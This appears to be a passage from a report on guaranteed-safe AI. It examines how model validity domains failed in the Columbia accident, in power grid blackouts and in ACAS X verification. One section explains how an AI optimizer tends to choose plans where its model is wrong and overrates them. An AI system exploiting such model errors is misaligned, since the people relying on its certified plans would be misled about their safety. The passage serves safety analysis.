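NASA's response to the accident included a standard for all kinds of models. The current revision, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements. Its term for a model's validity domain is the "domain of validation".

The standard scores a model on eleven factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. The first five concern the model as built and the other six concern a particular use of it.

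| Factor | What Level 4 requires |
|---|---|
| Data pedigree | All development data traceable to the real system, with acceptable accuracy and uncertainty |
| Verification | Reliable checks of the whole model, with all errors within requirements |
| Validation | All outputs agree with the real system over its full range of operation |
| Development review | Independent experts review the work and reproduce its assessment |
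| Development management | Controlled processes, with measurements used to improve them |
| Use assessment | The use is inside the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| Input pedigree | As for development data, but for the inputs to this run |
| Uncertainty | Statistical analysis of the output, covering all known sources of uncertainty |
| Robustness | Known sensitivity to most parameters, including most of the key ones |
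| Review of the use | As for the development review |
| Management of the use | As for development management |

A model reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. NASA advises against combining the scores, since a good review can't make up for missing validation. It also sets no minimum scores, so each program chooses its own thresholds and uses the scores to inform its judgment. In a presentation on the original version, NASA (2010) stressed that its scale "does not purport to measure credibility". Five of NASA's ten centers had declined to endorse the standard in 2008.

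The division into two groups separates errors in the model from errors in its use. For small debris, Crater might reach Level 2 on validation, which requires agreement with measurements of a representative system for at least some important outputs. On use assessment, the Columbia analysis would reach Level 1 at best, and Level 0 seems fairer. Level 1 allows major differences from earlier uses, but it still requires the model's assumptions to be acceptable for the new use, and Crater's developers had assumed small debris.

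If engineers use a model outside its domain of validation, they must attach a warning to the results with the limit, how far they exceeded it and an assessment of the consequences. Warnings about unsuitable uses must also reach the decision-makers. That requirement would have covered the gap in communication between the two meetings on January 24. But nobody could have assessed the consequences for Crater without new tests, so an honest engineer would have had to report them as unknown.

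The validation score has a weakness too, because it depends on someone's view of the system's "full range of operation". A team that believed large debris could never hit the shuttle might have given Crater a high score before the launch.

### Range checks in component libraries

A library of component models needs something similar for each part, since the engineer who uses a pump or resistor model rarely wrote it. The simplest method is to describe the limits in the documentation. That relies on engineers reading it, and a tool can't check a simulation against limits written in English.

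A Modelica model can also include assertions, which are conditions that a tool checks during the simulation. The Modelica documentation gives the example of a fluid model that is accurate between 250 and 400 kelvin and still reasonable between 200 and 500. The tool prints a warning and continues the simulation if the temperature leaves the narrower range, and it reports an error and the evaluation fails if the temperature leaves the wider one. Similarly, OpenModelica's *Buildings.Fluid.CHPs.BaseClasses.AssertPower* component warns the user when electric power demand goes outside the manufacturer's limits or changes too fast.

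Warnings are easy to ignore. According to OpenModelica's *ModelicaCompliance.Equations.Assert.AssertWarning*, a test of whether tools follow the Modelica language, a warning should not affect the model's behavior. In one test with a glycol mixture, OpenModelica logged a warning that a pressure was ten times its declared maximum. That may be harmless in a software test, but a proof that starts from the same equations would not include the warning.

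Assertions also omit the evidence for their limits, so a reader can't tell whether a limit of 400 kelvin came from a thousand measurements or from a guess. The limit also doesn't specify which outputs are accurate below it. A fluid model might predict density well up to 400 kelvin but viscosity only up to 350.

### Validity frames

Researchers have proposed putting this information in a form that software can read. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Bernard Zeigler's experimental frame, a specification of the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments with it. The frame has one part that generates inputs, one that checks that the conditions hold and one that examines the outputs. *Simulation validation using the compatibility between Simulation Model and Experimental Frame* describes both the frame and the model in a formal language, so a program can detect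 where they are incompatible.

A validity frame adds the comparison with reality. Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, worked out a frame for an electrical resistor. It records

- the property of interest, here the relation between voltage and current
- outside influences, such as the temperature of the surroundings and the frequency of the signal
- the experiments and the permitted error
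- the resulting range in which the model is valid

They compared Ohm's law with measurements at 50 °C, raising the voltage from 0 to 100 V. The model stayed within 0.001 amperes of the measured current up to 48.1 V. Above that voltage, the resistor's own heat changed its resistance too much. The limit differs at other temperatures, so a single number in the documentation would not be enough.

Validity frames are still a research idea. Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues write in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* that the concept has no precise and general definition yet.

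### A source and two resistors

Connecting two models can push one of them outside its range, even if both were within their ranges before. Suppose the resistor model, with its limit of 48.1 V, has a resistance of 250 ohms at 50 °C, and a model of a voltage source is accurate up to 100 V. An engineer sets the source to 80 V, which is within its range, and connects it to the resistor. The connection makes the two voltages equal, so the resistor is now at 80 V, above its limit.

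Ohm's law gives a current of 80/250 = 0.32 amperes. If the safety specification is that the current stays above 0.318 amperes, perhaps because it powers an alarm, the proof takes one line. But the real resistor heats up and lets less current through. In a simple model of heating, the error grows with the cube of the voltage, so here it would be 0.001 × (80/48.1)³ ≈ 0.0046 amperes. The real current is then about 0.315 amperes, which violates the specification.

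A tool could catch this by comparing the source's possible output with the resistor model's valid range, but that check is too crude for larger circuits. With two of these resistors in series, each gets about 40 V and both are in range. If the engineer replaces one of them with a 100-ohm resistor, the current rises to 80/350 ≈ 0.229 amperes, and the remaining 250-ohm resistor gets 57 V, which is outside its range.

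We therefore have to solve the whole circuit to find out whether each part is in range. That means using Ohm's law to check whether Ohm's law applies, but the permitted error lets us do this without circular reasoning. Suppose the source of the circuit with two 250-ohm resistors rises gradually from zero to 80 V. As long as both resistors are in range, each current is within 0.001 amperes of Ohm's law, which corresponds to 0.25 V. The same current flows through both, so each voltage is within 0.25 V of half the source voltage and can't exceed 40.25 V. A resistor would have to pass through the voltages between 40.25 and 48.1 V to leave its range, but the model is still valid there and those voltages are impossible under it, so both resistors stay in range.

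With the source at 96 V, the calculated voltage of 48 V is in range but the bound of 48.25 V is not, so the proof fails. The proof works only for source voltages up to about 95.7 V. Staying inside the validity domain is now a requirement to prove, like any other part of the safety specification.

### What a prover should do at the edge

If that proof fails, the simplest response is to refuse a certificate. In a gatekeeper design, a backup controller would then take over. This is a good default, but it assumes that a safe alternative exists. Columbia had to come down eventually, and the engineers found no re-entry path that would substantially reduce the heating near the damage. Refusing would still have been useful because it would have shown that the analysis supported no conclusion and that someone had to get pictures of the damage.

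A prover could also continue outside the tested range with a wider uncertainty. Van Mierlo and colleagues suggest recording how fast the error grows there, which may allow the range to be stretched when safety is not at stake. If the engineers have measured an error of at most 0.005 amperes up to 80 V, a proof can use that larger tolerance. But this is a second validity domain with a looser tolerance, like the wider temperature range in the fluid model. Without measurements, the cubic formula for the error is another model used outside its tested range. It would not predict, for instance, that the resistor burns out at 90 V.

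The remaining option is to switch to a more detailed model, such as one that includes the resistor's heating. That model has its own validity domain, and somebody has to validate it before it is needed. More general simulation codes for impacts existed in 2003, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this purpose because comparing their results with tests would have taken too long.

A well-designed prover would therefore not issue a proof without measured error bounds or a validated replacement for the model. This approach works only for limits on quantities that the model includes. Checks during operation, which a later section covers, can catch some of the problems that involve other quantities.

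### Why an optimizer goes to the edge

Crater's users went outside its tested range by accident. An AI system that searches for the best plan or design may leave its own model's tested range much more often, even with no intention to deceive.

Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and a model rates each of them with a normally distributed random error. The error has a standard deviation of 1 point for the 990 designs inside the model's validity domain and 10 points for the 10 outside it. Someone who picks a design at random has a 1% chance of picking one from outside. An optimizer that picks the highest-rated design has about a 99% chance of doing so, because the most overrated of the 990 is typically only about 3.2 points too high, and at least one of the 10 that the model rates poorly will almost always exceed that.

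The errors at the edge also tend to make a design look better than it is. If we want as much heat as possible from the 250-ohm resistor, Ohm's law gives a power of V²/250, so an optimizer will choose the source's maximum of 100 V. The predicted power is then 40 watts, compared with about 9 watts at 48.1 V. A small resistor would overheat at 40 watts, but the model leaves out overheating. Simple models often omit the effects that limit a real design, so they predict no harm from going past the limit.

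Van Mierlo and colleagues used an automated search to design an electrical filter that matched its requirements almost perfectly in simulation. When they built the circuit, it behaved significantly differently, because the search had used the resistor model outside its valid range of both temperature and frequency. They then added the validity ranges to the search and used more detailed resistor models, and the new circuit behaved much as the simulation predicted. The example shows that a search doesn't account for a model's limits unless they are included in it. It isn't evidence that the search favored invalid designs, because the requirements alone, with signals of up to 100 V and 1 megahertz, would have pushed a simple resistor model out of its range.

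Existing range checks are weakest in this situation. No one reads the warnings from thousands of automated runs, and Plexim's *Assert Range*, which documents a range check in a commercial simulation tool, notes that assertions may be partly disabled during scripted simulations. The problem also affects machine-learning models. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) points out that such a model may depend on the statistical properties of its training data. A plan that an optimizer selected for being unusually good is likely to differ from that data.

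Making every limit a hard constraint helps, but the optimizer will tend to pick solutions on the boundary, where there is no margin for an error in the limit itself. It can also pick cases that meet every limit but are unlike anything tested. Crater's validated ranges for diameter, and for length divided by diameter, would allow a cylinder 2 inches across and 40 inches long. Every input to the equation is in range, but the cylinder's volume is about 126 cubic inches, 42 times that of the largest test piece. Also limiting volume to the tested value would exclude this cylinder, but not a small piece that hits the joint between two tiles, because the equation has no variable for where the debris lands.

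## Power grids: large composed models compared with real disturbances

A power grid model combines thousands of submodels from many owners, and engineers can compare it with recordings of real disturbances. Crater, by contrast, was a single equation that nobody had tested on large debris. Grid balancing was among the first applications ARIA considered for Safeguarded AI, so the past performance of grid models is directly relevant to that plan.

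### How operators assemble a grid model

A grid model is a network of buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet. Everything connected at a bus has the same voltage, and the currents sum to zero, as at a Modelica connector. A static model uses these conditions to calculate a steady operating point, which consists of the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. A dynamic model adds differential equations for whatever changes over seconds, such as a generator's speed or its voltage regulator's response.

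No single organization has data on all the equipment. In Europe, each transmission system operator (a company that runs a high-voltage network) prepares an individual grid model of its own network. *Recommendation No 01/2025* (2025), from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, calls for a common grid model of the whole interconnected system. In a May 2025 test, ENTSO-E (2025), the association of these operators, merged all 32 of the individual models that its members had published. It was still harmonizing the calculation parameters. A successful merge shows that the files fit together, but some of them may still describe the grid wrongly.

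Operators use such models to check whether the grid is "N-1 secure", meaning that it would stay within its limits after losing any one line, transformer or generator. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), control-room software typically repeats its security checks every 5 or 10 minutes. Measurements keep the voltages and flows in the model up to date, but the settings of controllers and protective relays mostly come from the plant owners' files and are not measured for each check.

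Some of the component models are written in Modelica. The French operator RTE develops Dynawo, an open-source simulator that keeps these models separate from its solver. *A Survey of Open-Source Power System Dynamic Simulators with Grid-Forming Inverter* (2024) lists Dynawo's five modules, which range from steady-state calculations to stability studies of grids with a lot of power electronics. *Hybrid Symbolic-Numeric Framework for Power System Modeling and Analysis* (2020) mentions another simulator, GridDyn, which imports FMUs compiled from Modelica. The paper also introduces ANDES, a Python tool in which engineers write a component's differential-algebraic equations as text.

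Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, used ANDES to simulate hundreds of events on grids of different sizes. Most of their simulations covered only a couple of seconds of grid time.

| Model | Buses | Events | Processor time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE test system | 39 | 45 | 1.5 s |
| Northeastern North America | 140 | 54 | 2.5 s |
| Great Britain, with simplified generators | 2,224 | 68 | 9 s |
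| Synthetic grid | 2,000 | 53 | 15–18 s |
| Synthetic grid in a stressed state | 2,000 | 74 | 64–151 s |

The synthetic grid has 4,179 state variables, far more than validated integration can handle for nonlinear equations. Even ordinary simulation is slow at this size. Simulating the 74 events in the stressed state took between 79 minutes and 3 hours of processor time, or at least 10 to 23 minutes on eight processors, and an operator may switch several lines in that time.

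### August 1996: oscillations that should have died out

On 10 August 1996, a blackout in the western states left more than seven million people without power. Before the grid broke up, power swung back and forth between distant regions, and the swings grew. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) compares the recorded swings with the simulation that planners had relied on, in which the swings die out.

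A small model shows how engineers can get this wrong. Two regions joined by long lines behave like two weights joined by a spring. Let θ be the angle between the generators of one region and those of the other, measured from its steady value. Then

M θ″ + D θ′ + K θ = 0

where M is the inertia, K the stiffness of the connection and D the damping. The swings shrink if D is positive and grow if it is negative. D is the sum of many contributions, and some are negative, because a voltage regulator that reacts at the wrong moment can feed a swing. The total may be small even when the individual contributions are large, so a modest error in one of them can change its sign.

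Engineers usually state damping as the ratio ζ = D/(2√(KM)). Each cycle multiplies the size of a swing by about e^(−2πζ), so ten cycles reduce the swing to 15% of its original size if ζ is 3% and make it 6.6 times as large if ζ is −3%.

In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) used the standard database of dynamic models to simulate the actual sequence of events, including the line and generator failures. The result did not match the recordings of the outage. It came close only after they added several models and changed some of the data, so the original model had errors in both its structure and its parameters.

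They adjusted the model until it fitted, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been. Kosterev (2013) later made this point about models of electrical loads. Engineers in the West had built a composite load model whose mix of equipment depends on the climate zone. Kosterev wrote that they could tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but that such models predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

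### August 2016: solar plants that stopped during a fault

In August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused faults (short circuits) on transmission lines. Solar plants that had been producing about 1,200 MW then stopped supplying power. The models used in planning did not predict this because they didn't include the behavior that caused it. The official account is the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids.

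Solar panels produce direct current, which a software-controlled inverter converts to alternating current. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, from an association of grid engineers, gives two reasons why the inverters stopped. Some were set to stop whenever the voltage was outside 0.9 to 1.1 times its nominal value. Others stopped in response to an incorrect frequency measurement.

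A short calculation shows how the false frequency reading can arise. Suppose an inverter measures frequency by timing each cycle of the voltage wave. At 60 Hz, a cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds. If a fault distorts the wave and delays the end of one cycle by 1 millisecond, the inverter measures 17.7 milliseconds, or 56.6 Hz. An inverter with a lower limit of 57 Hz will stop, even though every generator on the grid is still turning at the right speed.

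Engineers could add the voltage limits to an existing inverter model as a rule that cuts the current when the voltage leaves a certain range, but the false reading required a different kind of model. Standard grid simulators describe an alternating voltage by its size and phase and don't calculate the wave itself, so they can't reproduce a distorted wave with any choice of parameters. Kosterev describes a similar problem with loads, whose behavior can depend on the point in the wave at which a fault occurs.

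### April 2025: a voltage rise in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. A 49-member expert panel published its 472-page final report in March 2026. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, all the operators' calculations on the morning of the blackout had shown that the Iberian system was N-1 secure.

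The blackout began with reactive power, which moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment in an alternating-current grid without doing any work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026), a power engineer at Imperial College London, explains in the talk *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line supplies reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which hardly changes, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. A lightly loaded line carries little current, so it supplies more than it absorbs and raises the voltage.

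In the half hour before the collapse, operators saw two episodes of oscillation, at 0.63 and about 0.2 Hz. They reconnected ten 400 kV lines and cut exports to France, and the oscillations subsided. But both measures also reduced the current in the lines, which raised the voltage. Bialek considers the overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage control a direct cause of the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, describes the voltage rise more mildly, as a natural result of the measures and within the operational range.

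From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that at a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power per megawatt of output. The reduction therefore removed about 100 megavars of absorption just as the voltage was rising.

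Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed:

- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected on overvoltage, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation.
- At 12:33:16, two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW.
- Within the next two seconds, plants in several regions disconnected another 928 MW.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe.
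- At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France opened.

Each lost plant also stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the next plant. The Granada plants alone had been absorbing 165 megavars. Automatic load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Bialek points out that shedding load further reduced the power flowing through the lines and raised the voltage again.

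### Where the Spanish models and the Spanish grid differed

Albustami and Taha report, from the final report, that the 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kV when it tripped, about 17 kV below Spain's limit of 435 kV. But the relay that tripped it measured the 220 kV side, where the transformer's fixed ratio made the voltage higher relative to its nominal value. An accurate calculation of transmission voltages can therefore fail to predict this trip.

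Some parameters were also wrong. According to ENTSO-E, many plants had protection settings that diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, and some plants disconnected sooner than the rules allowed. Operators could neither monitor nor control most rooftop solar systems, many of which also disconnected as the voltage rose.

Another error was an assumption about how generators behave. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, says its daily calculations always assumed that all generators comply with their obligations. The panel found that several large conventional generators reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The operator's conclusion about the whole grid depended on each generator guaranteeing some voltage control, so this was assume-guarantee reasoning with a false assumption.

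Both sides in the dispute over responsibility have something to lose, so their accounts warrant some caution. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large power companies, paid for EPRI's review, which stresses that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025. The panel's findings support part of each side's case.

Better models would not have removed every cause. Shunt reactors absorb reactive power, and ENTSO-E found that only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. An accurate forecast would have helped only if it had arrived early enough for them to act.

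The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but Albustami and Taha note that the panel's static models, even after the event, reproduce only 3 to 4 kV of it. The panel also simulated what might have prevented the collapse. The simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have stopped it, and that more inertia (heavier rotating machines) would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) agrees that a lack of inertia was not the cause. Both conclusions fit the mechanism, but the models miss at least 12 kV of the rise, which is a reason not to trust exact figures for how much margin would have been enough.

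The panel cannot fully repair the models either, because some of the evidence doesn't exist. The final report, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), says that plant owners had no fault recordings for some early trips. The panel could not identify why those plants disconnected, and it warns that its list of events may be incomplete.

### Rules for checking models against recordings

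The 1996 blackout led to the first serious rules. The western grid's coordinating council required power plants to undergo baseline performance tests, with updates every five years, and used the results to validate models. One test isn't enough because the behavior of plants and grids changes over time, according to NASPI, a North American group that promotes synchronized grid measurements.

Engineers can also check a plant's model without taking the plant out of service. After a disturbance, they feed the voltage and frequency recorded at the plant's connection point into the model, then compare the model's power output with the recorded output. Because this tests the plant's model alone, an error in it can't cancel an opposite error elsewhere in the grid model. A good match validates the model only for the kinds of disturbance recorded, which are its "domain of validation" in NASA's standard.

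Inverters have made power grids harder to model. NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* says that inverter models are far more complex than models of conventional generators and depend on software. A conventional generator's response to a fault depends largely on its mass and windings, but a manufacturer can change an inverter's response with new code or a new setting.

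The Blue Cut problem has kept recurring. Texas RE (2025), the regional reliability body for Texas, reports that ten major events since 2016 involved the loss of more than 15,000 MW from inverter-based plants. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more disturbances in 2024. In one, a fault on a 500 kV bus led to the loss of 1,046 MW from 28 solar and wind units. The plants stopped even though the protection systems had cleared all the initial faults normally.

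NERC compared the models for such plants with how the plants had actually behaved. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC's conclusion that models supplied for connection studies failed to reflect the plants' dynamic performance. Errors in these models are especially serious because planners use the studies to decide whether a plant may connect. Texas RE adds that 68% of facilities had settings that limited their ability to stay connected through a disturbance, often far more tightly than the hardware required.

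Models of inverter-based resources (IBRs) are deficient mostly for organizational reasons. *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, from MRO, a regional reliability body in the Midwest, attributes the problem to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigor. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) found that generator owners were not following NERC's voluntary recommendations, and that many did not have basic data on their own plants readily available. An owner who doesn't know a plant's settings can't supply a correct model of it in any modeling language.

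Regulators have therefore turned to binding rules. FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), an order from the US energy regulator, required NERC to submit new standards on data sharing, model validation, studies and performance by 4 November 2026. The proposed standards in a notice by FERC (2026) include one on the data that owners must supply and one on validating the whole-system model. In Europe, the Iberian panel recommended that operators verify protection settings and save a snapshot of the common grid model right after any major event. These measures should improve the models, but much of this work depends on a disturbance happening first.

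### Would a sound overapproximation have covered these events?

A supporter of guaranteed-safe AI could reply that these models failed because they tried to be exact, and that a sound overapproximation would have covered what happened. In each case we can ask how wide the overapproximation's bounds would have had to be, and whether operators could still have run the grid using bounds that wide.

To cover what happened in 1996, the range of possible damping had to include negative values. Suppose the model's damping ratio is 9% when no power flows between two regions and falls linearly to 3% at full transfer. If the real ratio at full transfer is −3%, the model is off by 6 percentage points. To allow for an error of that size, the operator must stay where the model predicts at least 6% damping, which means using at most half of the full transfer. The grid still runs, but customers at the receiving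 end have to replace the other half with local power, probably at a higher price. If the error could be as large as 9 points, the verifier would not approve any transfer.

The Blue Cut fire shows that a verifier needs a bound on how much solar power can stop at once. Suppose a region gets 10,000 MW from solar plants and has 3,000 MW of reserves that can respond in time. If the verifier must assume that any number of inverters may stop during a fault, it can approve only 3,000 MW of solar power. If engineers can show that no fault stops more than 1,200 MW, it can approve all 10,000 MW. The western grid survived the loss of 1,200 MW in 2016, so it could have withstood losses up to that bound. But 1,200 MW would have been wrong as a general limit on inverter losses, because ten events involved losses of more than 15,000 MW in total, an average of over 1,500 MW each.

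A real example for Iberia is Albustami and Taha's screening method, which comes close to a sound overapproximation of this kind of cascade. For each possible event, it calculates an upper bound on the voltage rise at every plant's relay and divides it by the relay's margin, the distance to its trip voltage. The method certifies that the event will cause no further trips only if the result is below 0.95 at every relay.

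Suppose a relay trips at 1.100 times nominal voltage, the voltage is now 1.090, and an event would raise it by 0.0085. The margin is 0.010, and the ratio of the rise to the margin is 0.85, so the method can certify this relay. If the voltage reading could be off by 0.002, the margin may be only 0.008, and the ratio rises to 1.06, which is too high to certify. If the reading could be off by 0.0066, the margin may be only 0.0034, and the method can't certify the relay for any event that raises the voltage by more than about 0.0032.

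Albustami and Taha tested 185 events on four grids with different amounts of data:

| What the operator knows about the voltage at the relay | Events certified |
|---|---|
| The exact value | 122 |
| A measurement at the plant, within 0.2% of nominal voltage | 110 |
| A calculation from grid-side measurements, with the transformer's impedance known within 5% | 77 |
| The same, within 10% | 61 |
| The same, within 20% | 24 |

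In detailed simulations, 130 of the 185 events caused no further trips during the one second that the researchers scored. With exact data, the method certified 94% of these safe events. When the transformer's impedance was known only to within 20%, it certified 18% of them, although the grid was no more dangerous. If the operator knew the transformer's ratio but had no measurement of the plant's power, the method could draw no conclusion about 79% of the plants.

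No plant that the method certified tripped within the time its certificate covered. But the method certified one load disconnection for only two seconds, and all four plants in that model tripped between 2.4 and 2.9 seconds after the disconnection. The certificates also hold only for a linearized model, a straight-line approximation around the current operating point.

Albustami and Taha then put their synthetic 2,000-bus grid into a state resembling Spain's before the collapse. The method certified 25 of 74 possible events and flagged 44 as dangerous, 33 of which caused further trips in simulation. It took 220 seconds, which fits within a control room's usual cycle. An operator with this result would have known the grid was fragile, and refusing to certify it would have been correct.

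They designed that test after the blackout, however, so they knew what it had to include. The method doesn't check events missing from its list or relays missing from the operator's database. Before April 2025, an engineer drawing up the list might well have left out rooftop panels or a transformer relay that trips without delay, and bounds on known quantities would not have made up for the omission.

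The Granada figures show roughly how much a bound wide enough for the real event would have restricted the operator. The static models account for at most 4 kV of a rise of up to 17 kV, so the operator would have had to allow for another 13 kV. To stay below the 417.9 kV at which the transformer tripped, the voltage would have had to start below about 401 kV. If the voltage could fall just as quickly, it would also have had to start above 397 kV to stay above the normal European minimum of 380 kV. That leaves a band of 4 kV, compared with the normal 40 kV. The voltage at Granada moved four times the width of this narrower band in a minute that morning, and the operator could not have kept the grid inside it with the equipment it was using.

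In the benchmark tests, 60 events pushed at least one relay to its trip level. Fast controls could restore the margins in time for 34 of them. For the other 26, the method could not certify any fast response, so operators would have to act before the event, for instance by postponing a switching operation. In the stressed 2,000-bus grid, no plant tripped when the renewable plants adjusted their reactive power in response to the voltage.

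Spain is now doing roughly this. Bialek reports that the operator has begun authorizing renewable plants to control voltage, as Portugal and several other countries already required. This makes the real voltage swings smaller, so the bounds can be narrower, and it gives the plants a specification to meet. But a proof can assume that the plants control voltage only if someone checks that they do, since Spain's conventional plants already had to meet a similar requirement in April 2025 and many didn't.

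## Aircraft collision avoidance: a proof about a model, and monitors that check the model

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-developed engineering example of a safety proof combined with checks on its assumptions. Researchers proved which advice to a pilot is safe under a physical model, and some of them also worked out how a program can check during operation whether the model still fits.

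### A table too large to read

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large passenger aircraft must carry. Both systems give the pilot only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". They are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which another aircraft, called the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

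ACAS X chooses its advice to pilots using a table of scores. Its designers computed the scores from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, applying a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The table covers about 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) judged the table too complex to verify directly, so they proved which advice is safe in which situation without using the table, and then compared the table with their results.

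### The model and its safe regions

Their model is hybrid, meaning that it mixes continuous motion with sudden decisions. In the simplest version, the two aircraft fly straight at each other and the intruder stays level. Let r be the horizontal distance between them, c the speed at which they approach, h the intruder's height relative to our aircraft, v our rate of climb and a our vertical acceleration. Then

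r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a

The model repeats the following steps any number of times:

1. ACAS X keeps its current advice or chooses any new advice that passes a safety test.
2. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies with the advice.
3. The aircraft move according to the equations for any length of time.

In the model, a pilot advised to climb must accelerate upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity (g/4) or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, and must not drop below that rate afterwards. Everything else about the pilot's response is nondeterministic. Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that if the first advice passes the safety test, no near collision ever happens in the model.

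The safety test depends on the slowest climb that still complies. Any complying pilot will be on that path or above it, so an intruder that stays more than 100 feet below the path, or more than 500 feet to the side, is safe however the pilot complies.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 1,000 feet per second, about 590 knots. ACAS X advises ours to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating upward at g/4, our aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains 39 feet. It takes about 5.6 seconds in all to get 100 feet above the intruder, so the advice is provably safe only if the aircraft are at least 6,100 feet apart.

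That figure assumes the pilot complies immediately. If the pilot flies level for three seconds first, the required distance is about 9,100 feet. In the comparison with the table, the researchers more cautiously assumed that the pilot might accelerate up or down at g/3 during the delay. Our aircraft could then be sinking at 32 feet per second when the pilot starts to comply, and would need 17 seconds to get clear. This change in the assumption about the pilot is enough to raise the required distance to about 17,600 feet, nearly three times the original figure.

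The natural way to write this test begins with "for all times t", but a computer can't run such a test billions of times by trying every t. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the boundary of the safe region by hand as a set of parabolas and straight lines, and proved that this version is equivalent to the original. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction, and that the paper's own method derives such boundaries automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety theorem from one version of the region to the other through a proved transformation of the model, without repeating the main proof.

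### What the comparison found

A point in the table counts as a counterexample if its advice fails the safety test and some other advice would pass. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) required advice to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. The 2016 work also considered a looser test, in which advice passes if later advice can still correct it.

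| Test | Pilot's delay | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed forever (2015) | none | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |
| Safe if followed forever (2015) | 3 seconds | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| Correctable later (2016) | 0 to 5 seconds | 32 to 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot |

The other 97.7% of points in the second row were not all safe, because they include points where no advice passes the test, for instance because the aircraft are already too close. Under the looser test, there were 11 to 14 billion of these. These points also make the counterexample counts hard to interpret. A longer delay can turn a counterexample into a point with no provably safe alternative, which lowers the count even though the situation is worse.

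In one counterexample, the table's advice causes the near collision. Our aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away horizontally, descending at 50 feet per second and closing at 180 feet per second. The aircraft pass each other after 22 seconds, when the intruder is 89 feet above our starting height. If we had kept climbing, we would have been about 1,000 feet above it. But the table's advice is "do not climb", so our pilot levels off after gaining 155 feet and passes just 67 feet above the intruder. The researchers traced this mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would pass each other, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

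In other cases ACAS X gives no advice when it should. In some, its advice leaves the pilot unable to avoid the intruder, whatever it advises later. For example, it tells a pilot to maintain a descent when "do not descend" would have worked. Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are harmless, however, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice on purpose and strengthens it later, and because advice can fail the safety test and still be safe.

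The proof was therefore useful mainly for finding suspicious cases in a system built by other means. The ACAS X team had independently found a very similar "do not climb" case through simulation, so some of these errors would have been found without the proof, but simulation can't show that a region is free of them.

### What the theorem assumes

Both versions of the work rest on a fairly long list of assumptions:

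- ACAS X knows the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, without changing its rate of climb or descent.
- Our aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed.
- Our pilot complies within a set delay and with a minimum acceleration. The standard values are five seconds and g/4, or three seconds and g/3 when the advice strengthens earlier advice.
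- There is only one intruder, and it has no collision avoidance system of its own.

Most aircraft fly straight most of the time, as Jeannin and colleagues point out, but an intruder that turns is not unusual. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) accounts for turns by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions.

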